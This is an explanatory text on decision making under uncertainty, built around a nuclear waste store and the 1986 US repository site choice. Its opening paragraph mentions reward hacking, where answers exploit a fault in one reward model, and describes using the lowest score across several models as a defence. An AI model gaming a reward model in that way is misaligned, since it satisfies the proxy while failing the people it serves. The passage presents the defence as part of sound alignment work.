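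*Pessimism across several reward models.* Developers can train several reward models and judge each answer by its lowest score, or by its average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 70, 68 and 66, and give another 95, 60 and 55. The second answer has the higher average, 70 to 68, but the first has the higher lowest score, 66 to 55, so the lowest-score rule favours it. Under that rule, an answer that exploits a fault in one model will fail unless the others share the fault. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why combining reward models helps. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further and trains against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

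This is maximin applied to reward models. Like planning for the worst in the lava experiment, it can reject good but unfamiliar options, because the models' scores for them differ. It also fails when every model makes the same mistake. For example, five models trained on judgements that ignore residents' acceptance will give similar but wrong scores.

### Compromises that a weighted sum cannot reach

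A program can also miss a good option because of how it combines the objectives, even if they are the right ones. Design D is efficient, meaning no other design does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Yet D, like option Z, is not the best under any set of weights. If ministers explored compromises by gradually changing the weights, the program would jump from B to C and never show them D, however small the changes.

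Chebyshev scalarisation can reach every efficient option. It compares each design with an ideal point that is better than any design on every objective, and picks the design whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimise the largest of wᵢ × (idealᵢ − scoreᵢ)

With an ideal of 100 on each objective, D falls short by 50, 40 and 40. The table uses weights of 1/50, 1/40 and 1/40, so each of D's weighted shortfalls is 1.

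| Design | Safety shortfall | Reversibility shortfall | Cost-saving shortfall | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 90 | 2.25 |
| B | 38 | 20 | 55 | 1.38 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 10 | 1.25 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 40 | 1 |

The same method works for any efficient option. A rival would have to match or beat that option on every objective to get its largest weighted shortfall down to 1, and no rival with different scores can do that. Wierzbicki's achievement formula uses the same idea but changes the reference point instead of the weights. The formula's small extra term also breaks ties here.

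Chebyshev weights do not measure how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, as swing weights do. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a weighted sum ranks the top three designs C, B, A, while the Chebyshev rule ranks them C, A, B. The Chebyshev rule is also harder to use in planning over time, because the largest shortfall of a whole plan is not the sum of the shortfalls at each step. It is still worth using if the ministers value balance for its own sake.

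## Goals that later experience may overturn

The ministers have to judge what a waste store will be worth to people who live with it for centuries, though nobody in the country has lived with one. March called this part of a decision a guess about future preferences. People can guess wrongly because they do not know how much they will value an outcome, because living with it will change what they want, or because it has results nobody has thought of.

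### Values that only experience reveals

In the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot assign some outcomes a utility in advance. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) applies the argument to becoming a parent. Paul concludes that neither choosing to have a child nor choosing to remain childless is rational if the choice rests on imagining what having a child would be like. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul describes the decision model as missing the value of the experience.

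Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, gives the smaller example of Vegemite, which he has never eaten. Someone offers him a bet on a coin toss in which he gets Vegemite on toast if it lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails. He knows how bad it is to lose £1, but not how good the toast would be, so he cannot work out the bet's expected utility.

His solution is to treat his own utility function as one more uncertain fact about the world. Each possible state now includes a statement about which utility function he has:

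EU(act) = Σ P(state, and my utility function is uᵢ, given the act) × uᵢ(act, state)

Suppose refusing the bet is worth 0 and losing £1 is worth −1. He thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the toast would be worth 5 to him and a 0.6 chance that it would be worth −2, which averages 0.8. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1, so he should refuse. If he thought he had an even chance of liking Vegemite, the toast would average 1.5 and the bet would be worth 0.25, so he should accept. He can work this out without any idea of what Vegemite tastes like, as long as he can assign probabilities to how much the toast would be worth to him.

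The probabilities have to come from other people's reports, and Paul objects that this makes the choice inauthentic. People want to make large decisions from their own point of view, and relying on statistics about strangers seems close to following a moral code they do not share. Pettigrew answers with the example of a survey in which 70 percent of people like the person deciding put a high value on being a parent. That person could reasonably infer a 70 percent chance of doing the same, but would drop the figure on learning that the respondents had drastically different values in every other part of life. The person is therefore using the survey as evidence about their own utilities rather than obeying the majority.

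This reply seems right as far as it goes, and other evidence can supplement surveys. *Expecting the Unexpected* points out that a new experience usually resembles some that a person has already had, so they partly know what it will be like. The ministers could ask people who live near storage sites for less dangerous waste about their experience. They would probably get a range of probabilities rather than one figure, and would then need a decision rule for credal sets.

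Paul's challenge applies only to people who use utilities to make or justify choices. Some economists regard a utility function as just a summary of someone's existing preferences, and Pettigrew accepts that the challenge does not apply to them. But their approach does not help ministers who have not yet formed a preference.

### Trying something to find out

People can sometimes learn how much they like something by trying it. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot built this into decision theory in 1975 under the name adaptive utility. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility*, develops their idea. The utility of a result r depends on an unknown "state of mind" θ, which stands for the person's true preferences, and the adaptive utility of r is its average over the possible states of mind:

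adaptive utility(r) = Σ P(θ) × u(r | θ)

For a single choice, this is the same as using the average utility function. The two differ over a series of choices, because the person can update P(θ) after each result.

Houlding's example is someone who buys an apple or a banana for lunch each day and has never eaten a banana. An apple is worth 1. A banana is worth 0 with probability p and otherwise 2, and eating one reveals which. Over n lunches, always buying apples is worth n. Someone who starts with a banana will go back to apples if it is worth 0 and otherwise keep buying bananas, so the expected total is

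p × (n − 1) + (1 − p) × 2n

This is more than n whenever p is below n/(n + 1). The banana is worth buying for a single lunch only if p is below 0.5, but it is worth trying at the first of five lunches if p is below about 0.83. If p is 0.8, the first banana has an expected value of 0.4, which is 0.6 less than an apple. But there is a 0.2 chance that each of the other four lunches will be better by 1, an average gain of 0.8. The expected total is therefore 5.2 if you try the banana and 5 if you buy only apples.

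A trial is worth less if its result is hard to interpret. For example, if the first banana might be unripe, a person needs more lunches ahead to justify trying one. Houlding also describes Erdem and Keane's study of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they consider only the next wash. *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) adds trial aversion, which resembles risk aversion but concerns trying things when one's preferences are uncertain.

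As with uncertain reward functions, the average is meaningless unless the possible utility functions share a scale. Houlding proposes asking people to compare pairs, each made up of a result and a state of mind. For example, they might say whether it is better to eat a banana as someone who loves bananas or an apple as someone who does not. These questions are strange because nobody chooses their own state of mind. Houlding admits that someone who could answer all of them would have much less reason to use adaptive utility, and suggests asking only about the best and worst results under each state of mind.

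A country cannot try out a full waste store for a week, but it could run a small retrievable one for some decades before deciding on the rest. As the lunches show, such a trial must reveal something about what people want, be reversible, and leave enough decisions still to be made for the lesson to be useful.

### When the goal itself will change

Adaptive utility assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same while the person learns more about them. But growing up beside a waste store may change what people want. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks whose preferences should count in such cases. In one of his examples, Fernando can make a binding promise now to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires. He wants to do this, but knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

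One answer is to give people whatever they will want when the result arrives, which works well for tastes. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for delivery on Friday, even when ordering on Monday. But the principle would also require people to accept any change in their values that made them easier to satisfy. Pettigrew thinks it gives too little weight to what people value now.

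The principle also has an odd implication for Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will care a great deal about having finished a book, but once she has finished, she will no longer care much. She will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so the principle counts against writing the novel. Pettigrew thinks writing it would be perfectly reasonable.

People could instead follow the values they would like to have. Someone who doesn't want children, for example, may wish they wanted them. But such wishes often change along with the preferences themselves, and then the person has to decide whether to follow their earlier or later wishes.

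Pettigrew's own answer is a weighted average of the person's utilities at different times:

utility of an outcome = Σ αₜ × (utility the person has at time t, if that outcome comes about)

The probabilities of events still come from the person's present beliefs. Suppose Aneri is choosing between working in conservation and joining the police. Conservation would leave her values unchanged and be worth 60 to her throughout. Police work would change her values, and would be worth 40 by her present values and 65 by her later ones. If her later values have a weight of w and her present values a weight of 1 − w, police work is worth 40 + 25w, so she should join the police only if w is above 0.8.

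Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to past and future selves who are closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories and values. This protects people from having to defer to a future self whose morals they reject, but he admits that it can make them too conservative. Someone who would be happy as a parent might decide not to adopt a child just because a parent's values are so far from their present ones.

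The formula shows what is wrong with the argument "I'll be glad I did it". Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus, each including a pill. The first offers lemon sorbet and a pill that makes diners love it, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The second offers chocolate ice cream and a pill that makes diners hate it, but hate lemon sorbet even more. Diners who choose the second menu will be glad they did not get the sorbet, while those who choose the first will wish they had chocolate. The first menu is still clearly better, because its diners will love what they are eating. A government that expects later residents to be glad it sealed the store should likewise compare how satisfied they would be with a sealed store to how satisfied residents used to an open store would be with an open one.

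When values are imprecise, Pettigrew suggests recording possible present values in pairs with later ones, much as analysts should record which beliefs go with which values. For example, the ministers may be sure that reversibility will deserve more weight in fifty years than it does today, without knowing how much it deserves at either time.

His reasons for choosing the weights suit one person's life better than a public decision. The people who live with the store in three hundred years will not be later versions of the ministers, and whether they resemble the ministers seems a poor reason to give them more or less weight.

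### Outcomes nobody has thought of

All these methods require a list of possible outcomes, and someone may later think of one that is not on it. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) studies how beliefs should change when people become aware of new acts, new consequences, or new links between the two.

In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism applies when people become aware of new possibilities. These take a share of the probability, and the probabilities of the old ones shrink but keep the same ratios to each other. Suppose the engineers give a store a 0.8 chance of staying sound and a 0.2 chance of leaking through corrosion. Then someone suggests that microbes in the rock might produce gas and burst the seal. If the engineers give this a probability of 0.1, the other two fall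 to 0.72 and 0.18, so staying sound is still four times as likely as corrosion. The theory also assumes that people rank gambles over familiar outcomes as they did before, so the ministers can keep the utilities they have already worked out.

The rule does not determine where the 0.1 comes from, so two people who follow it can end up with very different probabilities. Some philosophers also deny that the old ratios should always stay the same. If the engineers thought sites X and Y equally likely to leak, and the suspected microbes live only in salt like that at Y, they should now think Y is more likely to. A defender of the rule can reply that the evidence about where the microbes live changes the ratio, and the bare idea of gas-producing microbes does not. But people usually learn both at once. Discoveries can also show that something people thought possible is not, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey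 and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to allow for this.

Reverse Bayesianism explains what to do after a surprise, but the ministers have to choose a design beforehand. In 2017, Karni and Vierø added a model for people who know they are probably unaware of something. These people have a belief about how likely they are to discover an unknown consequence, and they assign it a utility even though they cannot describe it and it may not exist.

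Suppose designs B and C are worth 64 and 68 if nothing unforeseen happens. B uses familiar methods and has a 5 percent chance of an unforeseen result, while C has a 15 percent chance. If an unforeseen result is worth 0, B is better, scoring 60.8 to C's 57.8. If it is worth more than 30, C is better. The choice can therefore depend on the ministers' attitude to the unknown, and the model cannot determine what that attitude should be. They might estimate the chance of a surprise from how often similar projects have produced one. The value of an unforeseen result is much harder to defend, because they have to value something they cannot imagine.

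### Leaving the choice open

People can often do without exact answers to these questions by leaving the choice to someone who will know more. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) analyses how people choose between menus, sets of options from which they will later pick one. If they already know what they will want, a menu is worth only as much as its best item. But someone who is unsure whether they will want steak or salad tonight has a reason to prefer a restaurant that serves both.

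Suppose there are finitely many options and a person can rank every menu consistently. Kreps's theorem adds two conditions. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. And if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them after the menu has grown brings none either. These conditions hold exactly when the person ranks menus as if by the formula

value(menu) = Σ over possible later tastes s of [the highest U(x, s) of any option x on the menu]

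Suppose steak is worth 10 and salad 4 in one mood, and steak is worth 2 and salad 8 in the other, with each value already weighted by the chance of that mood. A menu with only steak is worth 10 + 2 = 12, and one with only salad is worth 4 + 8 = 12. A menu with both is worth 10 + 8 = 18.

The person does not have to name any moods, because the theorem constructs the list from how they rank menus. The theorem is therefore also useful when outcomes are unforeseen. Nehring (1999) interprets a preference for flexibility as a response to contingencies that people expect to arise but cannot foresee.

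Choices between menus cannot reveal how likely each future taste is, because doubling a taste's probability has the same effect as doubling all its utilities. Ahn and Sarver (2013) solve this by also looking at what people later pick from the menu. If people foresee their own tastes correctly, the two kinds of choice determine both the probabilities and the size of the utilities. Ahn and Sarver also describe how people behave if they completely overlook some of their later tastes.

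The ministers can use the same reasoning to decide when to seal the store. Sealing it now scores 100 if later generations want it closed and 0 if they want access. Leaving it open for good scores 0 if they want it closed and 100 if they want access. The ministers can also postpone the decision, which loses 10 points but lets later generations choose, so it scores 90 either way.

| Chance that later generations want closure | Seal now | Leave open for good | Postpone |
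|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 95 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 90 |

Postponing is best whenever the chance that they want closure is between 0.1 and 0.9, so ministers who can only place that chance between 0.3 and 0.7 know enough to postpone. Maximin and minimax regret also favour postponing, because its score is never below 90 and never more than 10 points below that of the best choice.

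The example also bears on a disagreement about adaptive utility. Cyert and DeGroot claimed that people should allow for what they will learn about their preferences even if they will learn the same thing whatever they do now. Houlding thinks this is a mistake, and for the lunches it is, because buying an apple today does not limit tomorrow's choice. The claim does hold for the store, because sealing it limits later choices. If the chance of wanting closure is 0.6 and nobody will ever learn more, sealing now is worth 60 and postponing only to seal later is worth 50. If later generations will know what they want, whatever the ministers do now, postponing is worth 90 and becomes the better choice.

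Overlooking a taste that people may later have makes flexibility look less valuable than it is. Suppose the ministers put the chance of closure at 0.95 and are about to seal the store. Then someone points out that later generations may want to use the waste as fuel. If the ministers give this a probability of 0.1 and reduce the other probabilities in proportion, the chance of closure falls to 0.855. Sealing is now worth 85.5, so they should postpone.

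Postponing is harder to justify if delay is dangerous. Suppose the chance that later generations will want the store closed is 0.6, and a war or flood might wreck an open store before they choose. If a wrecked store scores 0, postponing is still better than sealing as long as the chance of wreckage is below a third. If it scores −900, sealing is better once that chance is just over 3 percent.

Later generations may also be less able to choose well. They could lose the records, the engineers or the money, or misjudge what would suit them. If they pick the wrong option with probability e, postponing is worth 90 − 100e. If the chance of closure is still 0.6, sealing now is better when e is above 0.3.

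The scores so far count only what later generations want. Suppose the present generation wants closure and its wishes have weight w. If later generations are equally likely to want closure or access, postponing is better only when w is below 0.4. If w is 0.5 or more, sealing now is better no matter how likely later generations are to want access. Fernando has the same reason to make his binding promise if his present wish to give to charity has enough weight. Economists have extended Kreps's approach to people who prefer a smaller menu because they want to commit themselves.

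Generations may also keep postponing the decision. If each is as unsure as the last but expects the next to know better, each will pass the decision on and lose another 10 points. After five postponements, even a perfect choice is worth only 50, the same as sealing the store at the start if closure and access were equally likely. The ministers should therefore postpone only if they can say what later generations will know that they do not.

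## Checking the decision and knowing when to stop

Ministers who decide not to postpone the choice should check how easily it could turn out to be wrong. They can vary the weights on the objectives, add an objective that may be missing, and drop each one in turn. They can also compare the result with unaided judgement and ask what could make the choice embarrassing later.

### Varying the weights

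Centroid weights, the average of all the weightings that fit the ministers' ranking, put design A ahead of design C by only 0.56 points. Suppose a share t of the total weight moves from safety to cost saving. A scores 90 for safety and 10 for cost saving, so it loses 80t. C scores 70 and 90, so it gains 20t. A's lead becomes

0.56 − 100t

and disappears when t reaches 0.0056, or about 0.6 of a percentage point. Nobody can state weights that accurately.

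A small lead does not always mean that the wrong choice would lose many points. Suppose the ministers had only two designs to choose from: F, which scores 80 for safety, 76 for reversibility and 78 for cost saving, and G, which scores 77, 80 and 79. Centroid weights put F ahead by 0.61 points, close to A's lead over C. But F trails G by at most 0.67 points under any weighting that fits the ranking, while A can trail C by 23.3. Analysts should therefore report how much the ministers could lose, as well as whether the winner changes.

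In the 1970s the decision analysts Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards used the term "flat maximum" for cases like F and G, where large changes in the weights hardly affect the value of the result. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, worked out when to expect one. In his model, each option has scores x and y between 0 and 1 on two objectives, and the options lie on the curve xᵃ + yᵃ = 1. When a is high, an option can score close to 1 on both objectives. The table applies his formula to someone whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 but who chooses with equal weights.

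| Trade-off | Scores of the option chosen | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (a = 8) | 0.92 on both | 2% |
| Moderate (a = 2) | 0.71 on both | 11% |
| Severe (a = 1.1) | 0.53 on both | 29% |

McClelland expected moderate trade-offs to be the most common in practice. Once analysts remove dominated options, the remaining ones are good in different respects, so the weights matter more. In one of his examples, experts rated 80 kinds of bullet for the Denver police on how well they stopped an attacker and how rarely they killed. Whatever the weights, the best bullet was always one of three. If the right weight for stopping an attacker was 0.7, equal weights would select a bullet with only 65 percent of the value of the best one.

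### Adding and dropping objectives

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C scores 68 and its closest rival, B, scores 64. Suppose a missing objective deserves a weight of v, and the other weights shrink in proportion. B overtakes C if

v × (B's lead on the missing objective) > (1 − v) × 4

B needs a lead of 36 points if v is 0.1, 16 points if it is 0.2, and 9.3 points if it is 0.3. The analysts can therefore ask whether anyone can think of a criterion that deserves a fifth of the weight and on which B beats C by at least 16 points. Acceptance by residents does not qualify, because C does better than B on it. Design D does better than C on acceptance, but would overtake C only if acceptance had a weight above 0.46.

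Dropping an objective shows how far the choice depends on it. In this table, the remaining weights keep their proportions.

| Objective dropped | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 64 | 68 | 55 |
| Safety | 28 | 66 | 66 | 60 |
| Reversibility | 67.1 | 57.1 | 75.7 | 52.9 |
| Cost saving | 71.3 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 53.8 |

C ranks third if cost saving is left out. It may still be the right choice, but ministers who have told the public that safety comes first should be ready to explain choosing it.

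### Unaided judgement and later embarrassment

The ministers should rank the designs themselves before they see the totals. If a minister prefers A but C has the higher total, the analysts can break C's 9-point lead into its parts: −10 for safety, +3 for reversibility and +16 for cost saving. The minister can then say which part looks wrong. A minister who doesn't think 80 points of cost saving can make up for 20 points of safety disagrees with the weights. If the minister accepts all three figures and still prefers A, they may have another objective in mind.

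The ministers can look for what might embarrass them later by imagining that an inquiry has condemned the store in thirty years' time and writing down the reasons it would probably give. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes a related method called assumption-based planning, which looks for the assumptions that would ruin a plan if they were false. C, which scored 70 for safety and 90 for cost saving, falls behind B if its true safety score is below 62 or its true cost-saving score is below 70. The engineers should say how likely each of these errors is before anyone signs a contract.

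### When to stop asking

The ministers can stop asking about weights when the largest remaining regret of their chosen design is less than the cost of the next question, because even a perfect answer could not gain them more than that regret.

To apply the rule, ministers need the cost in the same units as the scores. If the 100-point cost-saving scale covers €8 billion and has a weight of 0.2, one point of overall value is worth €80 million divided by 0.2, or €400 million. Suppose another round of public consultation would cost that much, including a year's delay. Ministers who have chosen F can stop, because they can lose at most 0.67 points, which is less than the consultation would cost. Ministers who have chosen A because of its centroid score could lose 23.3 points, so they should look for a better question.

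If no available question could reduce the regret enough to justify asking it, the ministers should choose by whichever rule they have adopted and record that the weights remain unsettled. McClelland suggests that a 20 percent loss from wrong weights may hardly matter when scores are very unreliable, while a 5 percent loss may justify more work in decisions about health and safety. A low regret does not justify ending the search for missing objectives.

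If two answers contradict each other, the analysts should check that both questions used the same ranges, then show the minister the conflict and ask which answer to change. If the minister stands by both, the analysts can keep the weightings that fit either answer, along with those in between, and see whether the conflict affects the choice.

Suppose a minister consistently says that reversibility weighs 0.6 times as much as safety, but one answer implies that cost saving weighs 0.4 times as much as safety and another implies 0.2. Design C is the best by 4 points at 0.4, but loses to B by 0.56 points at 0.2. C never loses by more than that at any weight in between, so the ministers can choose C without resolving the contradiction. If the possible loss were large, they should look for a missing objective, or accept that the minister has no settled preference and use a rule for incomplete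 preferences.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis for decisions in which people have an estimate but do not know how wrong it might be. The analyst chooses a minimum acceptable result and measures each option's robustness:

robustness = the largest h for which the result is acceptable in every case within h of the estimate

Suppose B and C have estimated values of 64 and 68, but C uses less familiar methods. For each unit of h, B could be worth 1 point less than its estimate and C could be worth 2 points less. If the ministers require at least 55 points, B's robustness is 64 − 55 = 9 and C's is (68 − 55)/2 = 6.5, so B is more robust. If they require 62, B's robustness is 2 and C's is 3. C becomes the more robust choice when the requirement passes 60.

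Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, objects that info-gap analysis searches outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong. Ben-Haim recommends the method for severe uncertainty, when there may be little reason to focus on cases near the estimate. Suppose the cost of retrieving the waste could be from €1 billion to €100 billion, and the estimate is €10 billion. Plan X is acceptable only if the cost is between €5 billion and €15 billion. Plan Y is acceptable unless the cost is between €12 billion and €13 billion. Info-gap analysis ranks X above Y because X has a robustness of €5 billion, compared with €2 billion for Y, even though Y fails in only a small part of the range.

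Defenders reply that the estimate is the best information available, and that h has no upper limit, so the method does not assume the truth is close to the estimate. But the search stops at an option's first failure, so it ignores that Y works at higher costs. Sniedovich's objection is strong in cases like this, but matters less for B and C, whose results only get worse as the error grows.

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap analysis is a form of maximin, because it judges an option by its worst result at each distance from the estimate. Ben-Haim answers that maximin requires people to know the worst case, while info-gap analysis requires them only to say what result they need. Both seem right, since an analyst can rewrite the calculation as a maximin problem, but ministers may find it easier to name a minimum result than the largest possible error. With maximin, they would choose C if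 the largest possible h were 3 and B if it were 6.

### Doing well enough in most cases

Robust satisficing means choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of possibilities. It is common in Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts run a computer model many times with different assumptions and look for the conditions in which each policy fails. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for new technology, and both together, using 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The combined policy could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology became more productive at larger scale or users could learn about it by adopting it.

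Mogensen and Thorstad see the main attraction of robust satisficing as protection against a poor best guess about the probabilities. A policy that is best under one probability distribution may be disastrous under others that the evidence allows. They think two other decision rules, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin, give too much weight to a single extreme distribution. Robust satisficing instead ranks options by how much of the credal set (the set of distributions the evidence allows) makes them acceptable.

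To say how much of the set, someone has to measure the size of its parts. This looks like assigning probabilities to the distributions, which could then be averaged into a single distribution, and the method was meant to avoid that. Mogensen and Thorstad offer the reply that the measure is not a probability if no distribution in the set is uniquely correct. But they point out that supporters often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one is correct. The reply also fails when analysts count possible futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen.

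It is also unclear why an option should only have to be good enough. Simon's reason for satisficing was that it saves effort, but this does not explain why ministers with a complete list of options should ignore differences among the acceptable ones. On its own, the rule could even permit an option when another is better in some respect and worse in none. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest ruling out unacceptable options first, then choosing among the rest on other grounds.

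Mogensen and Thorstad also compare the rule to an election in which each distribution votes for every option it makes acceptable. If the standard is fixed, this approval voting avoids the vote-splitting that affects the acceptability index, though they accept that other voting methods might work better. Lempert and colleagues usually define "good enough" by regret, because decision makers do not want their choice to look foolish beside the available alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, partly because an outcome can be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented it.

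The result can depend on the score required. For each waste design, the table gives the share of the triangle of possible weights in which the design reaches a required score, counting every point equally.

| Required score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 70% | 100% | 96% |
| 65 | 58% | 46% | 75% |
| 80 | 9% | 0% | 0% |

A different design comes out best in each row, so the rule is most useful when something outside the comparison sets the standard, such as a legal limit or the point at which a leak would make a region uninhabitable.

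### The choice of five American sites

A 1982 US law required the Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites for the country's first repository for high-level nuclear waste and to recommend three for detailed study. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) describes an analysis designed to help with that choice. The Department of Energy (1986) published the full calculations.

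The analysts used 14 measures for the period before the store closed. Eight counted deaths, with separate measures for workers and the public, for radiation and other causes, and for the site and transport. The others covered scenery, archaeology, wildlife, disruption to local communities, the cost of the store and the cost of transport. For the period after closure, they estimated radioactive releases during the first 10,000 years and the next 90,000.

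Four senior managers at the department supplied the trade-offs. They judged a public death as bad as $4 million of extra cost and a worker's death as bad as $1 million. The analysts could then express all the effects before closure in millions of dollars, where a lower total was better.

| Site | Rock | Deaths | Environment and communities | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
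| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

The analysts expected all five sites to perform extremely well after closure, with utilities between 99.76 and 99.99 out of 100. Combining the two periods therefore left the sites in the same order as in the table.

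That order held in most of the tests. It stayed the same when the analysts multiplied the value of avoiding deaths by 25, doubled the value of avoiding disruption to communities, changed the attitude to risk, or raised or lowered every site's store costs by 35 percent. It also held until safety after closure had more than 99 percent of the weight, which would mean accepting over 350 cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. Under pessimistic assumptions about releases, however, Yucca Mountain dropped out of the top three once the period after closure had about 35 percent of the weight, which would mean accepting about two deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards.

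Dropping costs changed the order much more, moving Hanford from last place to first. The sites differed by up to $5.45 billion in cost but by only $158 million in everything else before closure. The department explained that earlier screening had removed sites with poor safety or environmental prospects but had not considered cost, so the remaining sites were similar in most respects except cost.

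On 28 May 1986 the Secretary of Energy announced that the president had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, according to Exchange Monitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986). These sites ranked first, third and fifth. The Department of Energy explained its choice in *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986). Official guidelines placed costs among the least important factors, and the cost estimates were still preliminary. The department also wanted different kinds of rock, in case one proved unsuitable. It chose Deaf Smith County over Richton Dome because Deaf Smith County was usually among the top three when officials combined the measures in different ways, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth.

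The Department of Energy had some good reasons not to follow the ranking. It was choosing three sites to study, not one to build on, and the three best individual sites need not make the best set. Hanford was the only basalt site and Yucca Mountain the only tuff site, so any set with three kinds of rock had to include both. The department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985), published before the ranking, had already stated that the method would not settle the choice by itself.

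The argument from costs is weaker. The same guidelines gave the most importance to safety after closure and, for the period before closure, put radiation safety above the environment and communities. Hanford came last on both kinds of safety. It ranked first when costs were excluded only because it would do little harm to the environment and local communities. The differences in safety were small, but officials who excluded costs because of the guidelines should have explained why the guidelines' other priorities did not count against Hanford.

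Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*, points out that the department chose the three sites without analysing them as a set. Because each study would cost about $1 billion, he also considers studying the sites one at a time. Studying all three at once would cost $3 billion. If each site independently had a 0.8 chance of being suitable, studying them in turn and stopping at the first suitable one would cost an average of $1.24 billion. However, this could delay the store if the first site proved unsuitable.

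A National Research Council board reviewed and praised the method. But the board had twice advised the Department of Energy to involve outside experts in the assessments, and in a letter printed with the department's analysis, it regretted that the department had not done so. The board saw no sign of bias but warned that relying on insiders could raise concerns about it.

Outsiders might also have questioned the list of objectives, which did not include acceptance by the host state. Including it would have put Richton Dome ahead of Yucca Mountain only if the difference in acceptance was worth more than $1.1 billion, over twice the value the managers gave to avoiding the worst disruption to communities. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. Nevada fought the project, and Congress stopped funding it in 2011, before the repository was built.
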